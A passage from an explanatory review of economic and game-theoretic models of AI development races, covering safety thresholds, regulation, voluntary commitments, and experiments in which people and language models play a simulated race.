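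In the 2026 model, by contrast, a firm's neglect of safety matters only if that firm wins. Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita explain that adding rivals weakens each firm's incentive to race, because each firm has less influence on who wins and fewer resources. But it also makes each firm less likely to bear the penalty for neglecting safety, which partly offsets this effect. In equilibrium, the firms' combined speed still rises with the number of firms.

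Polborn's 2025 assumption fits a market in which several companies run powerful systems and any of them could cause a catastrophe. But it also implies that five equally loose systems are no more dangerous than one, because they all share the same unknown limit. If each system could fail independently, and the players kept the choices in the α = 3 column, the total risk would be about 13% with two players and more than 21% with five. The claim that extra competitors reduce danger is therefore hard to rely on when companies use different methods and make different mistakes.

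### Which policies lower the risk?

In the 2026 model, consolidation lowers both the speed of the race and the conditional risk if the merged firms keep the industry's total resources. In the illustration, four firms that share the resources of two well-funded ones have a conditional risk of 12.2%. Merging them into two lowers it to 9.4%, and merging them into one lowers it to 5%, while the average wait for AGI grows from two years to five. In the 2025 model, merging ten players into two increases the danger, and only a merger into one removes it. A regulator that can't reduce the industry to fewer than two firms should therefore first ask whether a catastrophe could come from any system or only from the winner's.

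Limits on computing power and other resources reduce the conditional risk only above the critical number of firms. Below it, extra resources can make firms safer, so Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. In the illustration, going from three poorly funded firms to two well-funded ones lowers the conditional risk from 10.8% to 9.4%. This change also brings AGI much sooner, which is a serious drawback if society needs the time to prepare.

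A firm can also commit itself to caution. The Harris School of Public Policy reports that rivals should respond to a credible commitment by slowing down, and that everyone can end up better off. Suppose one of two well-funded firms cuts its spending on speed from about 19% of its resources to 10%, which lowers its risk to 5%. Its rival then cuts its risk from 9.4% to 7.9%, and both firms' expected payoffs rise. The commitment has to be binding, because otherwise the first firm would raise its risk to 8.9%.

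RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* finds that such commitments between countries depend on verification, and that a country can't prove its restraint without first overseeing its own AI industry. Fear of a shared catastrophe deters some cheating, but not cheating aimed purely at coming first.

Rivals may also speed up when one laboratory slows down. In Gan's model, a slight slowdown by one of n laboratories makes the others slow down only if the prize is more than n(n − 2) times the value that each surviving laboratory keeps in any case. This condition always holds with two laboratories, but with five the prize must be more than 15 times that value, or the rivals speed up.

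A public project that puts safety first could reach AGI before a private firm does, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that the entry of such a project can improve welfare in some environments. In one example, the project has five times the resources of one well-funded firm, spends 4% of them on speed, and has a 2% risk of disaster. With five private firms in the race, it lowers the conditional risk from 13.4% to 11.4%, partly because the firms fear a rival's victory less and become more careful. With two private firms, the conditional risk falls from 9.4% to 7.3%, but the firms become slightly less careful because the project may win first, which makes waiting less worthwhile. These results assume that private firms get nothing if the public project wins. If it licensed its system to them, they would have less reason to hurry in both cases.

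## A repeated race in which only the unsafe firm is at risk

In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), a firm that cuts corners risks only its own earnings, whereas in most of the models so far a disaster hurts every firm, whoever caused it. The race lasts for many rounds, and firms learn by copying whoever does well. The journal version, *To Regulate or Not* (2020), adds that believing a race is under way can be enough to start one. People and language models have since played versions of the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* and *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026).

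### Rounds, speed and setbacks

Two firms each need W steps of progress to reach a decisive AI system. A safe firm completes one step per round. An unsafe firm completes v steps, where the speed factor v is greater than 1, so it needs only W/v rounds. The first to finish wins the prize V, and firms that finish together split it.

The firms also sell ordinary AI products during the race, sharing a market worth b per round in proportion to their speeds. A safe firm pays c per round for its precautions. The paper usually sets b = 4, c = 1 and v = 1.5. These values produce the deadlock described at the start, in which two safe firms earn 1 each per round, two unsafe firms earn 2 each, and a lone unsafe firm earns 2.4 while its safe rival earns 0.6.

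An unsafe firm runs two risks. In each round it may be found out, in which case it sells nothing in that round. It may also suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned, including the prize. The probability of a setback is p_r times the share of rounds in which the firm is unsafe. If p_r is 60%, a firm that is unsafe half the time faces a 30% chance of a setback. A firm that is always safe faces none, so in the terms used so far, p_r is p_U and the residual risk p_S is zero.

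For a firm that is always unsafe, the whole expected payoff is multiplied by 1 − p_r. At worst, the firm ends up with nothing, so the disaster loss D is zero.

Han and colleagues consider three strategies. A firm can be always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe, which means that it is safe in the first round and then copies its rival's choice from the previous round.

They measure payoffs as an average per round. A safe winner collects V after W rounds, or V/W per round. An unsafe winner collects the same prize in W/v rounds, which comes to vV/W. With V = 10,000, W = 100 and no detection, the payoffs per round are:

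| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 51 | 0.6 |
| Always unsafe | 152.4 × (1 − p_r) | 77 × (1 − p_r) |

Against an unsafe rival, the safe firm earns 0.6, which is its income from ordinary sales minus the cost of its precautions. It cannot win the prize, because in this model the faster firm always does.

### How imitation chooses between strategies

A Nash equilibrium describes firms that work out their best replies. Han and colleagues use evolutionary game theory, which asks instead which behaviour spreads when firms imitate success. They follow a population of 100 virtual firms that race in pairs. From time to time one firm compares its average payoff with another's and may copy it. If the other firm earns Δ more, the probability of copying is

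1/(1 + exp(−βΔ)),

where β measures how strongly firms respond to differences in payoff. At β = 0.1, a firm copies one that earns 10 more with a probability of 73%, and one that earns 50 more with a probability of 99%. Very occasionally a firm tries a strategy at random. These experiments are so rare that the whole population nearly always follows one strategy, and Han and colleagues calculate how much of the time it spends on each.

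If one firm tries being safe in a population of unsafe firms, its strategy will probably die out, but sometimes it spreads to every firm. An unsafe strategy can likewise take over a safe population. In a large population, a safe takeover is more likely than an unsafe one if a safe firm's payoffs against a safe rival and an unsafe one add up to more than an unsafe firm's. Safety is then called *risk-dominant*, where "risk" means the risk of misjudging a rival, not the risk of a disaster.

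Risk dominance also applies without a population of imitators. A choice is risk-dominant if it is the better one for a firm that thinks its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. In the two-firm race described at the start, safety became risk-dominant at a disaster probability of about 13.1%.

### Three thresholds in a short race

When the race is short and the prize is large, ordinary sales hardly matter, so we can leave them out. In units of V/W, a firm's payoff is then ½ when both firms are safe, ½(1 − p_r)v when both are unsafe, (1 − p_r)v when only that firm is unsafe, and zero when only its rival is unsafe.

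Two safe firms do better than two unsafe ones when ½ is greater than ½(1 − p_r)v, or

p_r > 1 − 1/v.

Han and colleagues call safety the preferred collective outcome above this threshold. For safety to be risk-dominant, ½ + 0 must be greater than (1 − p_r)v + ½(1 − p_r)v, which gives

p_r > 1 − 1/(3v).

The same payoffs give a threshold between these two, which Han and colleagues don't derive. Mutual safety is a Nash equilibrium when a firm with a safe rival does at least as well by staying safe, so ½ must be at least (1 − p_r)v. That means

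p_r ≥ 1 − 1/(2v).

| Speed factor v | Safety collectively better above | Mutual safety an equilibrium from | Imitation selects safety above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% | 55% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 67% | 78% |
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 83% |
| 3 | 67% | 83% | 89% |

Han and colleagues divide the range of risk into three zones, with boundaries at 33% and 78% when v = 1.5. In the *innovation zone*, below 33%, firms cut corners and earn more than if they were all safe. In the *dilemma zone*, between 33% and 78%, firms would earn more if all were safe, but imitation makes them unsafe. In the *compliance zone*, above 78%, firms are safe without any regulation.

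The equilibrium threshold, p_r = 67%, splits the dilemma zone in two. When p_r is between 33% and 67%, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, and an agreement to be safe needs penalties for cheating. Between 67% and 78%, it is a stag hunt, and verification might be enough to sustain an agreement. For example, at p_r = 70%, a firm stays safe if it thinks its rival is at least 82% likely to be safe. Below 33%, the race is a deadlock.

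The conditionally safe strategy doesn't change these thresholds, although similar strategies often sustain cooperation in other repeated games. The unsafe firm is ahead after the first round. The conditional firm then speeds up to match it, but never catches up or wins the prize.

The innovation zone is as large as it is because Han and colleagues average payoffs over the length of the race, so a prize won in two thirds of the time counts for 50% more. Averaging suits a firm that can enter a new race as soon as the last one ends, but it suits a single race for a decisive AI system much less well. If firms cared only about their total winnings, two unsafe firms would share the same prize as two safe ones, with an added chance of losing it. Safety would then be collectively better at any setback probability above zero, and the other two thresholds would be 50% and 67% whatever the speed factor.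 A firm might also value speed because it discounts the future. At a discount rate of 10% a year, finishing in two years instead of three makes the prize worth 10% more, which gives the thresholds in the table's first row.

Imitation is a questionable description of how firms behave in an industry with only a few leading companies. Firms in the model compare expected payoffs, which already include the chance of a setback, but real firms can copy only what they see. Until the first setback, an unsafe firm just looks fast and successful, so real imitation would probably favour cutting corners even more than the model implies. The process also requires firms to survive many races and learn from them, which is plausible when the setback is a failed product or a recall, but not when it is a disaster that nobody survives.

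### More than two firms

With N firms in the race, safety is still collectively better above 1 − 1/v, because a larger group divides the prize into smaller shares whether its members are safe or not. But the condition for imitation to select safety becomes

p_r > 1 − 1/(N·H_N·v),

where H_N is the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/N. It comes from the different groups a firm might find itself in. A safe firm gets a share of the prize only if every other firm is safe too, and that share is 1/N. An unsafe firm always gets a share, from 1/N if everyone is unsafe up to the whole prize if it is the only one, and those possible shares add up to H_N.

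For five firms at v = 1.5, the threshold is 94%. The next table adds the equilibrium threshold, which is 1 − 1/(Nv) by the same reasoning as before.

| Firms | Safety collectively better above | Mutual safety an equilibrium from | Imitation selects safety above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 67% | 78% |
| 3 | 33% | 78% | 88% |
| 5 | 33% | 87% | 94% |
| 10 | 33% | 93% | 98% |

In a large group, at least one firm is likely to be unsafe, and one unsafe firm is enough to take the prize from all the safe ones. The dilemma zone therefore grows with the number of firms until the compliance zone has almost disappeared. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that more rivals make a race more dangerous, but in their model a careful firm can still win by luck. If the fastest firm in Han and colleagues' race usually but not always won, the thresholds would rise less steeply.

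### When the prize is far away

In a long race, the prize is spread over so many rounds that firms care mainly about ordinary sales. Two safe firms each earn 1 per round, while two undetected unsafe firms each earn 2(1 − p_r), so safety is collectively better when p_r is above 50%. The threshold is 50% because precautions take half of each safe firm's revenue. The speed factor doesn't affect this comparison because two equally fast firms split the market evenly.

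Detection now has a large effect because the unsafe firm loses what it cares about. The table applies Han and colleagues' formulas with the same b, c and v.

| Chance of detection per round | Safety collectively better above | Always-safe firms displace unsafe ones above | Conditionally safe firms displace unsafe ones above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 64% | 25% |
| 20% | 48% | 46% | 24% |
| 50% | 33% | Any level | 17% |

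With a 50% chance of detection, always-safe firms take over even if unsafe development never causes a setback. Yet whenever p_r is below 33%, firms would earn more if they were all unsafe. Firms are then too cautious, the reverse of the short race's dilemma, and Han and colleagues conclude that less monitoring would raise welfare, by which they mean the firms' average payoff. This measure leaves out customers, who are presumably the reason for monitoring AI products.

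They also state that speed doesn't affect the zones in a long race. That holds for the collective threshold and the conditional strategy, but not for always-safe firms, which lose more of the market to a faster rival. Without detection, increasing v from 1.5 to 3 raises these firms' threshold from 64% to 80%.

The low figures for conditionally safe firms depend on a doubtful step, which is leaving the setback out of their payoff formula. Such a firm turns unsafe after one round with an unsafe rival and stays unsafe for the rest of the race, so by the paper's own rule it should then face almost the full setback probability. Including the setback raises the threshold without detection from 25% to 50%, the level at which safety becomes collectively better, so conditional firms no longer appear excessively cautious.

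### What happens if the setback is shared?

Han and colleagues test whether their results depend on the setback being private. In a variant of the model, a safe firm loses a fraction γ of its earnings when its unsafe rival suffers a disaster. At γ = 0 the setback is private, and at γ = 1 the safe firm loses everything too.

Exposing the safe firm to its rival's disaster makes almost no difference in the short race. A safe firm with an unsafe rival has already lost the prize, so in a disaster it can lose only the 0.6 per round it earns from ordinary sales. With those sales included, moving from γ = 0 to γ = 1 raises the threshold at which imitation selects safety from 77.5% to 77.7%. The collective and equilibrium thresholds don't change, since neither involves a safe firm with an unsafe rival. In Tan's pre-emption game, the shared loss can be enormous, but it cancels out because the leader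 and follower bear it equally.

In the long race, sharing the setback favours unsafe firms, because ordinary sales make up most of what either firm earns and safety no longer protects the safe firm's sales. Without detection, the threshold rises from 64% to 74% for always-safe firms and from 25% to 50% for conditionally safe firms. Han and colleagues count the second change as an improvement in welfare, because between 25% and 50% unsafe firms earn more as a group. They also observe that holding unsafe firms responsible for bad outcomes limits unsafe conduct.

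The journal version's abstract calls the results robust to collective setbacks, but this holds only because a disaster in the model can at most cancel earnings. A catastrophe that killed people or bankrupted the industry would also hurt a firm that had earned nothing.

To see how much this matters, suppose each affected firm also loses D, averaged over the rounds of the race just as the prize is. In a short race, imitation then selects safety above

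[1 − 1/(3v)] / [1 + 4D/(3V)]

if only unsafe firms bear the loss, and above

[1 − 1/(3v)] / [1 + 2D/(3V)]

if all firms do. The shared version assumes that one unsafe firm creates the full risk and that a second adds nothing to it. At v = 1.5 the thresholds are:

| Loss beyond earnings | Safety collectively better above | Imitation selects safety above, private loss | Imitation selects safety above, shared loss |
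|---|---|---|---|
| D = 0 | 33% | 78% | 78% |
| D = 4V | 3.7% | 12.3% | 21.2% |
| D = 9V | 1.8% | 6.0% | 11.1% |

Private and shared setbacks give the same threshold only in the first row. When a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, sharing the loss nearly doubles the risk at which imitation selects safety, because a careful firm can no longer escape its rival's disaster. The extra loss also shrinks the innovation zone from a third of the range of risk to less than 2%. Thresholds as high as 33% and 78% therefore apply to commercial failures and have little bearing on catastrophes.

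### Regulation in the three zones

Han and colleagues conclude that safety rules can do harm. If p_r is 10% in the short race, two unsafe firms expect to earn about 69 each per round, while two safe firms expect 51. A rule that made both firms safe would therefore reduce their expected earnings by about a quarter. Unsafe firms finish sooner, and that gain outweighs the small chance of losing everything.

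This argument is reasonable for a technology whose failures hurt only its maker. But if a disaster cost each firm four times the prize, the collective threshold would be 3.7%, and the same rule would greatly benefit the firms at a 10% risk. The public's losses also matter. If a setback did the public harm worth ten times the prize and the firms lost only their earnings, safety would be better for firms and public together at risks above about 3%. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, makes the related criticism that existing models mostly describe winner-takes-all races and neglect users, institutions and social pressure.

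Later papers take the zones as given and use them to compare policies. By this standard, a good policy makes firms safe in the dilemma zone and leaves them alone in the innovation zone, while a policy that makes them safe in both zones over-regulates.

In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), a safe firm can punish an unsafe rival by slowing it down, for instance by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to collaborate with it. The punisher loses some speed too. If both lose enough to stop making progress, the unsafe firm never wins, and punishing firms displace unsafe ones throughout the dilemma zone. A milder punishment that takes 0.75 off each firm's speed lowers the upper threshold from 78% to about 67%. Punishment can therefore work even when it hurts the punisher as much as the target, which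 is unusual in models of cooperation.

Punishment becomes a problem when it slows the punished firm a lot and the punisher only a little. The punisher can then get ahead and win the prize, so safety spreads even at low risk, where the firms would have earned more by skipping safety precautions.

Rewards avoid this problem. A safe firm rewards another safe firm by speeding it up, perhaps by sharing staff or knowledge. If the reward adds 1 to the receiver's speed and slows the giver by 0.5, rewarding firms displace unsafe ones when the risk is above 67%. Rewarding firms don't last, because safe firms that accept rewards and give none do better, but they help the population become safe. Rewards change nothing in the innovation zone. Punishment is usually stronger in the dilemma zone, so Han and colleagues recommend rewards when nobody knows how risky a technology is and punishment when the risk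 is clearly high. That advice treats needless caution and needless danger as comparable mistakes. If the danger is a catastrophe, a regulator who is unsure of the risk has good reason to prefer punishment.

A voluntary pledge might remove the need to know the risk. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021), two firms can agree before the race starts that they will act safely. Only a firm that breaks its pledge faces punishment, from its rival or from an outside institution. A firm that refuses to pledge can cut corners without being punished, but a rival that was willing to pledge will then cut corners too.

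This works because a firm that refuses can no longer easily beat a careful rival. Ignoring the cost of making a pledge, a willing firm expects a payoff of ½ with a willing rival and ½(1 − p_r)v with one that refuses. A firm that refuses expects ½(1 − p_r)v with either. Willingness is therefore better whenever p_r is above 1 − 1/v, which is exactly where safety is collectively better. The dilemma zone disappears and the innovation zone is unchanged. In the full model, some firms still pledge and then cheat if the punishment is too weak. Anthropic's conditional willingness to slow down, described above, follows the same pattern.

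Han and colleagues analyse pledges only between pairs of firms and leave larger groups to future work. Extending the analysis may not be easy, because if five firms will be safe only when all five agree, one refusal leaves none of them bound by the pledge.

How often firms act unsafely can also depend on which firms compete with each other. In the original model any firm may compete with any other, but *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* places firms in networks. If every firm competes with the same small number of neighbours, the zones hardly change. Unsafe conduct becomes much rarer, in both short and long races, if a few firms compete with very many others and most compete with only a few. A regulator might then influence the whole industry through the best-connected firms.

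Detection on its own achieves little in a short race. Even if an unsafe firm were detected in every round, it would lose its ordinary sales but keep the prize, and the upper threshold would fall only from 77.5% to 76%. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) makes detection more effective by letting a regulator slow down the firms it catches. Suppose the regulator has a 50% chance of catching an unsafe firm and completely stops any it catches, so that a safe rival wins. On the paper's assumptions about who then gets the prize, the upper threshold falls from 78% to about 24%. Since this is below 33%, such a regulator would also over-regulate slightly.

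Bova and colleagues model regulators as private companies that the government licenses and pays, and that must spend money to detect unsafe conduct well. They find that paying a bounty for each unsafe firm caught leads regulators to stop investing in detection. AI companies see how good a regulator is before they decide how to behave, so a good regulator finds only safe companies and earns no bounties. Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators except when they miss unsafe conduct that they should have found, which requires the government to be able to discover those failures itself.

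## What people and language models do when the risk level changes

The virtual firms in the repeated race copy whoever earns more, but real people may not. In July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han published a test with human players, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They adapted the race from Han and colleagues and varied how likely an unsafe winner was to lose everything.

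### The rules of the experiment

Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that supplies participants for research, and 340 of them finished the study. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a comprehension test five times. Everyone who finished received £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus that depended on their choices.

Each participant played a company in a race against one other participant. In every round, both chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The payoffs per round were the same as in the original race. They ranged from 0.6 units, for a player who chose safe development when the rival chose unsafe, to 2.4 units for that rival. A hundred units were worth £2.

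The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20% chance of being the last, for an expected length of nine rounds. The player who had gone further by the end won a prize of 100 units, and tied players split it.

The winner then risked a setback that would wipe out everything it had earned in the race. As in the original race, the probability was a fixed maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had been unsafe. If players tied, both faced this risk. The loser never did, and kept its earnings from the rounds however often it had been unsafe. In the original model, an unsafe firm runs the risk whether it wins or not.

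Each pair raced once, with a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. Domingos and Han registered the comparison between 60% and 90% before collecting data. They added the 10% level after many participants played the first round unsafely, which they had not expected from the original model.

### What game theory predicts at each level

Domingos and Han add a fourth strategy to the original three (always safe, always unsafe and conditionally safe). Like the conditionally safe strategy, it copies the rival's previous move, but it starts with an unsafe round. They call it "conditionally antisocial safe"; this report calls it "unsafe opener".

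If the only choices were always safe and always unsafe, mutual safety would be an equilibrium once the maximum risk reached about 52%. Adding the unsafe opener removes that equilibrium. Against an always-safe player, it gains half a step by playing unsafe in the first round, then copies its rival's safe moves and finishes half a step ahead, which wins it the whole prize. In a nine-round race with a 90% maximum risk, this single unsafe round carries only a 10% chance of a setback. The unsafe opener earns an average of about 97 units, compared with the 59 that two always-safe players each expect from a tie. It earns more when the maximum risk is lower, so always playing safe is never an equilibrium.

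At risk levels of 10% and 60%, the equilibria are the strategy pairs in which both players are unsafe throughout, whether each player is always unsafe or starts unsafe and then copies the other.

At a 90% risk of catastrophe, two always-unsafe players expect only 6.8 units each. If one becomes conditionally safe, it falls half a step behind in the first round and stays there because it then matches its rival's moves. It loses the prize but also avoids the risk of catastrophe, and its expected payoff rises to 16.6 units, so mutual unsafety is no longer stable.

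Two conditionally safe players both stay safe and earn 59 units each. If a player starts unsafe against a conditionally safe one, the other retaliates, and the two then take turns being unsafe. At 90% risk, the player who started unsafe earns about 47 units, so it does better to start safe. At 60% risk, it earns about 62, slightly more than 59, so conditional safety narrowly fails. By the same calculation, conditional safety would hold at a risk of about 65% or higher.

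When the maximum risk is 90%, conditional safety is the only equilibrium among these four strategies, but a strategy outside the four can do better against it. Suppose a player facing a conditionally safe rival stays safe until the ninth round and then plays unsafe once. The race has a 20% chance of ending before the rival can respond, in which case the player who deviated wins outright. This gains about 5 units on average even at that risk level, so some unsafe rounds there could be good play that the four-strategy analysis does not cover.

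### What people did

The table compares the participants' behaviour with the predictions of the evolutionary model, in which strategies spread by imitation. The predictions come from *Humans Are More Diverse* and are for strong imitation. The observed rates cover the second round onwards. The last column gives the setback probability for a winner that was unsafe at the observed average rate.

| Maximum risk | Equilibrium strategies | Predicted unsafe choices | Observed unsafe choices | Winner's setback risk |
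|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Always unsafe, unsafe opener | 99.2% | 64.0% | 6% |
| 60% | Always unsafe, unsafe opener | 98.0% | 55.8% | 33% |
| 90% | Conditionally safe | 1.9% | 56.4% | 51% |

People played unsafely just as often at 90% risk as at 60%, although the model predicts a sharp drop. They were much more careful than predicted at the two lower risk levels and much less careful at the highest, where a typical winner had roughly an even chance of losing everything.

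People chose the unsafe option about 8 percentage points more often at 10% risk than at the other levels. The difference is only just statistically significant, and it may partly reflect who took part. Domingos and Han recruited the 10% risk group later, and 69% of it came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% risk group. The effect of the risk level is no longer significant in regressions that adjust for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

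Domingos and Han can reproduce the human pattern by making imitation very weak and random experiments more common. With their best-fitting value, a player copies another who earns 50 units more only 62% of the time, not much more often than chance. They chose that value to fit the same data, so the match only weakly supports the model. The strong-imitation prediction may also have been the wrong one for this experiment. Participants raced once and learned whether they had suffered a setback only when the race was over, so they couldn't learn from failure or copy anyone more successful. Companies that raced many times might behave more like the strong-imitation prediction.

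The rival's behaviour mattered more than the risk level. The next table converts the coefficients from the fullest regression into probabilities for a player who was safe in the previous round and would otherwise have a 50% chance of playing unsafe.

| Change in the player's situation | Chance of playing unsafe |
|---|---|
| The rival was unsafe in the previous round | 65% |
| The player is one step further behind a rival that was also safe | 57% |
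| The maximum risk is 90% instead of 10% | 45% |

Being behind thus had a somewhat larger effect than moving from the lowest risk to the highest, although the effect of risk could easily be zero. But the paper's title overstates the importance of falling behind, because the pattern holds only for players who had just been safe. Among those who had just been unsafe, the ones who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to be unsafe again. The regression shows no clear single effect of position across all situations.

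The evidence for the influence of the rival's last move is stronger, but it also depends on the method. Domingos and Han's preregistered analysis allows each pair its own general level of unsafe play, and there the estimate is less than half as large and narrowly misses statistical significance. They describe the findings about rivals and position as exploratory and warn that the regressions do not isolate the effect of one round on the next.

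Participants' attitudes to risk didn't help to predict their choices in the race. Beforehand, each participant picked one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70 units. Those who picked riskier gambles were no more likely to develop unsafely.

### Language models in the same race

In August 2026 Phu-Hoa Pham and colleagues, including Domingos and Han, published *Humans Are More Diverse*, in which seven language models play the same two-player game. In each race a model played against a copy of itself. Five are small, cheap models from OpenAI and Google, and the other two are Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The table shows how often the OpenAI and Google models chose unsafe development, with ten races at each risk level.

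| Maximum risk | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | People, for comparison | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 83.8% | 64.0% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| 60% | 80.1% | 72.3% | 70.8% | 55.8% | 49.6% | 15.1% |
| 90% | 69.9% | 53.9% | 62.6% | 56.4% | 56.7% | 14.5% |

The three Google models chose the unsafe option less often as the risk rose, but they still chose it more than half the time when the risk was 90%. The two OpenAI models' choices hardly changed with the risk. One mostly chose the safe option at every risk level, and the other chose each option about half the time.

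Claude Opus 5 was the only model that switched sharply from unsafe to safe choices as the risk rose. It was unsafe in nearly every decision at 10% and in almost none at 90%. Its overall unsafe rate of 33% implies that it was almost always safe at 60% too. This is the best policy for two players who are sure to act alike. If both are safe, each expects 59 units. If both are unsafe, each expects 61 at 10% risk and far less than 59 at the higher levels. The policy is not the equilibrium at 60%, where a player would do better by opening unsafe. Because Opus 5 played only against itself, the races don't show how it would treat a rival that opened unsafe.

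Claude Sonnet 5 made unsafe moves in 22% of its first five rounds. Of the seven models, it came closest to people in that its rival's previous move was the best predictor of its next one.

The wording of the prompt could matter far more than the risk level. For five of the models, Pham and colleagues added a description of the company's executive to the prompt, in six versions from very cautious to very risk-seeking. Switching from the most cautious version to the most risk-seeking raised unsafe play by between 50 and 98 percentage points. The increase for GPT-5.4-nano was 98 points, whereas changing the risk of losing everything changed its unsafe play by at most 8 points.

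### How varied were the players?

Pham and colleagues sorted the players' first five rounds into eleven groups, each with similar sequences of moves and positions. People appeared in all eleven. Every run of Claude Opus 5 and 93% of the runs of Claude Sonnet 5 fell into two groups, and 95% of the runs of GPT-5-nano fell into three.

GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe about as often as people in the first five rounds (54% against 56%), but about half of the model's runs fitted none of the eleven groups. A researcher who used it as a stand-in for human players would get the average about right but miss most of how people play.

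The comparison is a little unfair because it sets 340 different people against 60 runs of a single model with the same instructions. One person playing 60 times would probably look repetitive too. Unsafe play varied widely across the seven models, from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Each model's narrow range would matter most if several competing companies relied on the same model for advice.

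Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three, four or five players, using only the two OpenAI models. In groups of three, four and five, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model's unsafe rate rose steadily with group size, although additional firms make safety harder to sustain in the repeated-race model. The risk level again made little difference. In five-player races, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 20% of the time when the maximum risk was 10% and 24% when it was 90%. A larger group also changes the payoff in each round and lengthens the prompt, so Pham and colleagues don't treat these figures as the effect of group size alone.

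Pham and colleagues thoroughly tested understanding of the game only in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that is not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. Its rate of unsafe play ranged from zero to about a third depending on the story used to present the same game. Larger models would presumably do better at the arithmetic, but without such a test, we can't tell whether GPT-5-nano's steady caution came from reasoning about the game or from a bias toward the word "safe".

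### When everyone shares the disaster

In both studies a setback hurts only the player who took the risk. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested language models in a game where a disaster affects all the players. The game has no race or prize, but players face a similar choice about how much to give up for safety. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120 units, they all face the same chance of losing whatever they have kept.

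The group does best to pay nothing when the risk of catastrophe is below 50%, and to pay exactly 120 in total, or 20 each, when it is above 50%. Four of the five language models paid about 20 at every risk level above zero. The fifth, Grok 4.20, usually paid far more than the group needed. Four of the five paid even when the risk was zero and there was no loss to prevent.

Three of the models usually identified which strategy earned more at a given risk and changed their answer as the risk changed, but they kept paying the same amount. When Huynh and colleagues then told the models that only their own cash mattered, GPT-5.6 Luna paid about 8 units at a 10% risk and 20 at a 90% risk, while the other models' payments still changed little between those levels. A player that strongly dislikes risk might sensibly pay its full share even at 10%, so the payments at zero risk are the clearest sign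 of a fixed habit.

One unreliable player could make an otherwise successful group fail. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target. When a copy of Qwen3-235B replaced one of them, the group reached it in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually skipped the last payment and the others had left no margin for a missed payment.

People have responded strongly to the risk level in this kind of game. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) introduced the game with human players, and half of the groups reached the target when the risk was 90%, compared with none at 10%. So the race experiment doesn't show that people generally ignore announced probabilities. A rival who might pull ahead may distract them from the risk, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

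### Small stakes and known odds

A setback in the race cost the winner a little over £2, but they still kept the £2 fee, so in the models' terms the disaster loss D was zero. The experiment therefore didn't test whether people would be as careless about a disaster much worse than losing. This is a serious gap because a large D lowers the thresholds in most of the models to a few per cent.

Domingos and Han chose a private setback to isolate each player's incentives. They accept that many real safety failures harm other companies or society as a whole, and that their race is shorter and simpler than real technological competition. They want later experiments to use longer races and to add monitoring, liability, binding commitments or a coordinated slowdown. Pham and colleagues likewise value the game for the control it gives them, and limit their conclusions to the models and prompts they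 tested.

Domingos and Han also recommend reducing competitive pressure, which goes beyond their evidence. Every participant had a rival, and the researchers acknowledge that they varied only the risk, not the competition. A group of participants who developed the technology alone would have shown how much of the unsafe play came from having a rival.

The participants also knew their exact risk, because the instructions gave them the formula for the setback and the screen showed their current risk in every round. AI companies don't have an exact figure, and their leaders may disagree with their rivals, or with each other, about whether the risk is 1% or 50%. Both studies list uncertainty about real capabilities among their omissions, and neither varied how sure the players were of the risk. Uncertainty might make people more cautious, or it might let each player choose an estimate that justifies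 going faster.

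## Risk that accumulates while firms race or pause

In the race experiment, as in most of the models so far, a single random draw at the end decided whether a disaster happened. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models a risk that continues over time. Two firms can be exposed to it for years, and either can slow down, pause or speed up at any moment.

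### From a hazard rate to the value of a firm

A hazard rate, λ, is the disaster risk per unit of time, given that no disaster has happened yet. (Tan used the same letter for the rate at which safety research produces results.) If the hazard is a constant 3% a year, the chance of no disaster in t years is exp(−0.03t), which is 97% after one year, 74% after ten and 22% after fifty. If the hazard changes over time, the exponent is minus the total hazard accumulated so far.

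A firm weights each future moment's profit by this survival probability and also discounts it at a rate r. With a constant hazard λ, a steady profit of 1 a year is worth 1/(r + λ), so the hazard has the same effect as adding λ to the discount rate. At r = 10%, a hazard of 3% lowers the firm's value from 10 years' profit to 7.7, and a hazard of 10% lowers it to 5. In this model, a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits and costs them nothing else.

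### Capability, safety and speed

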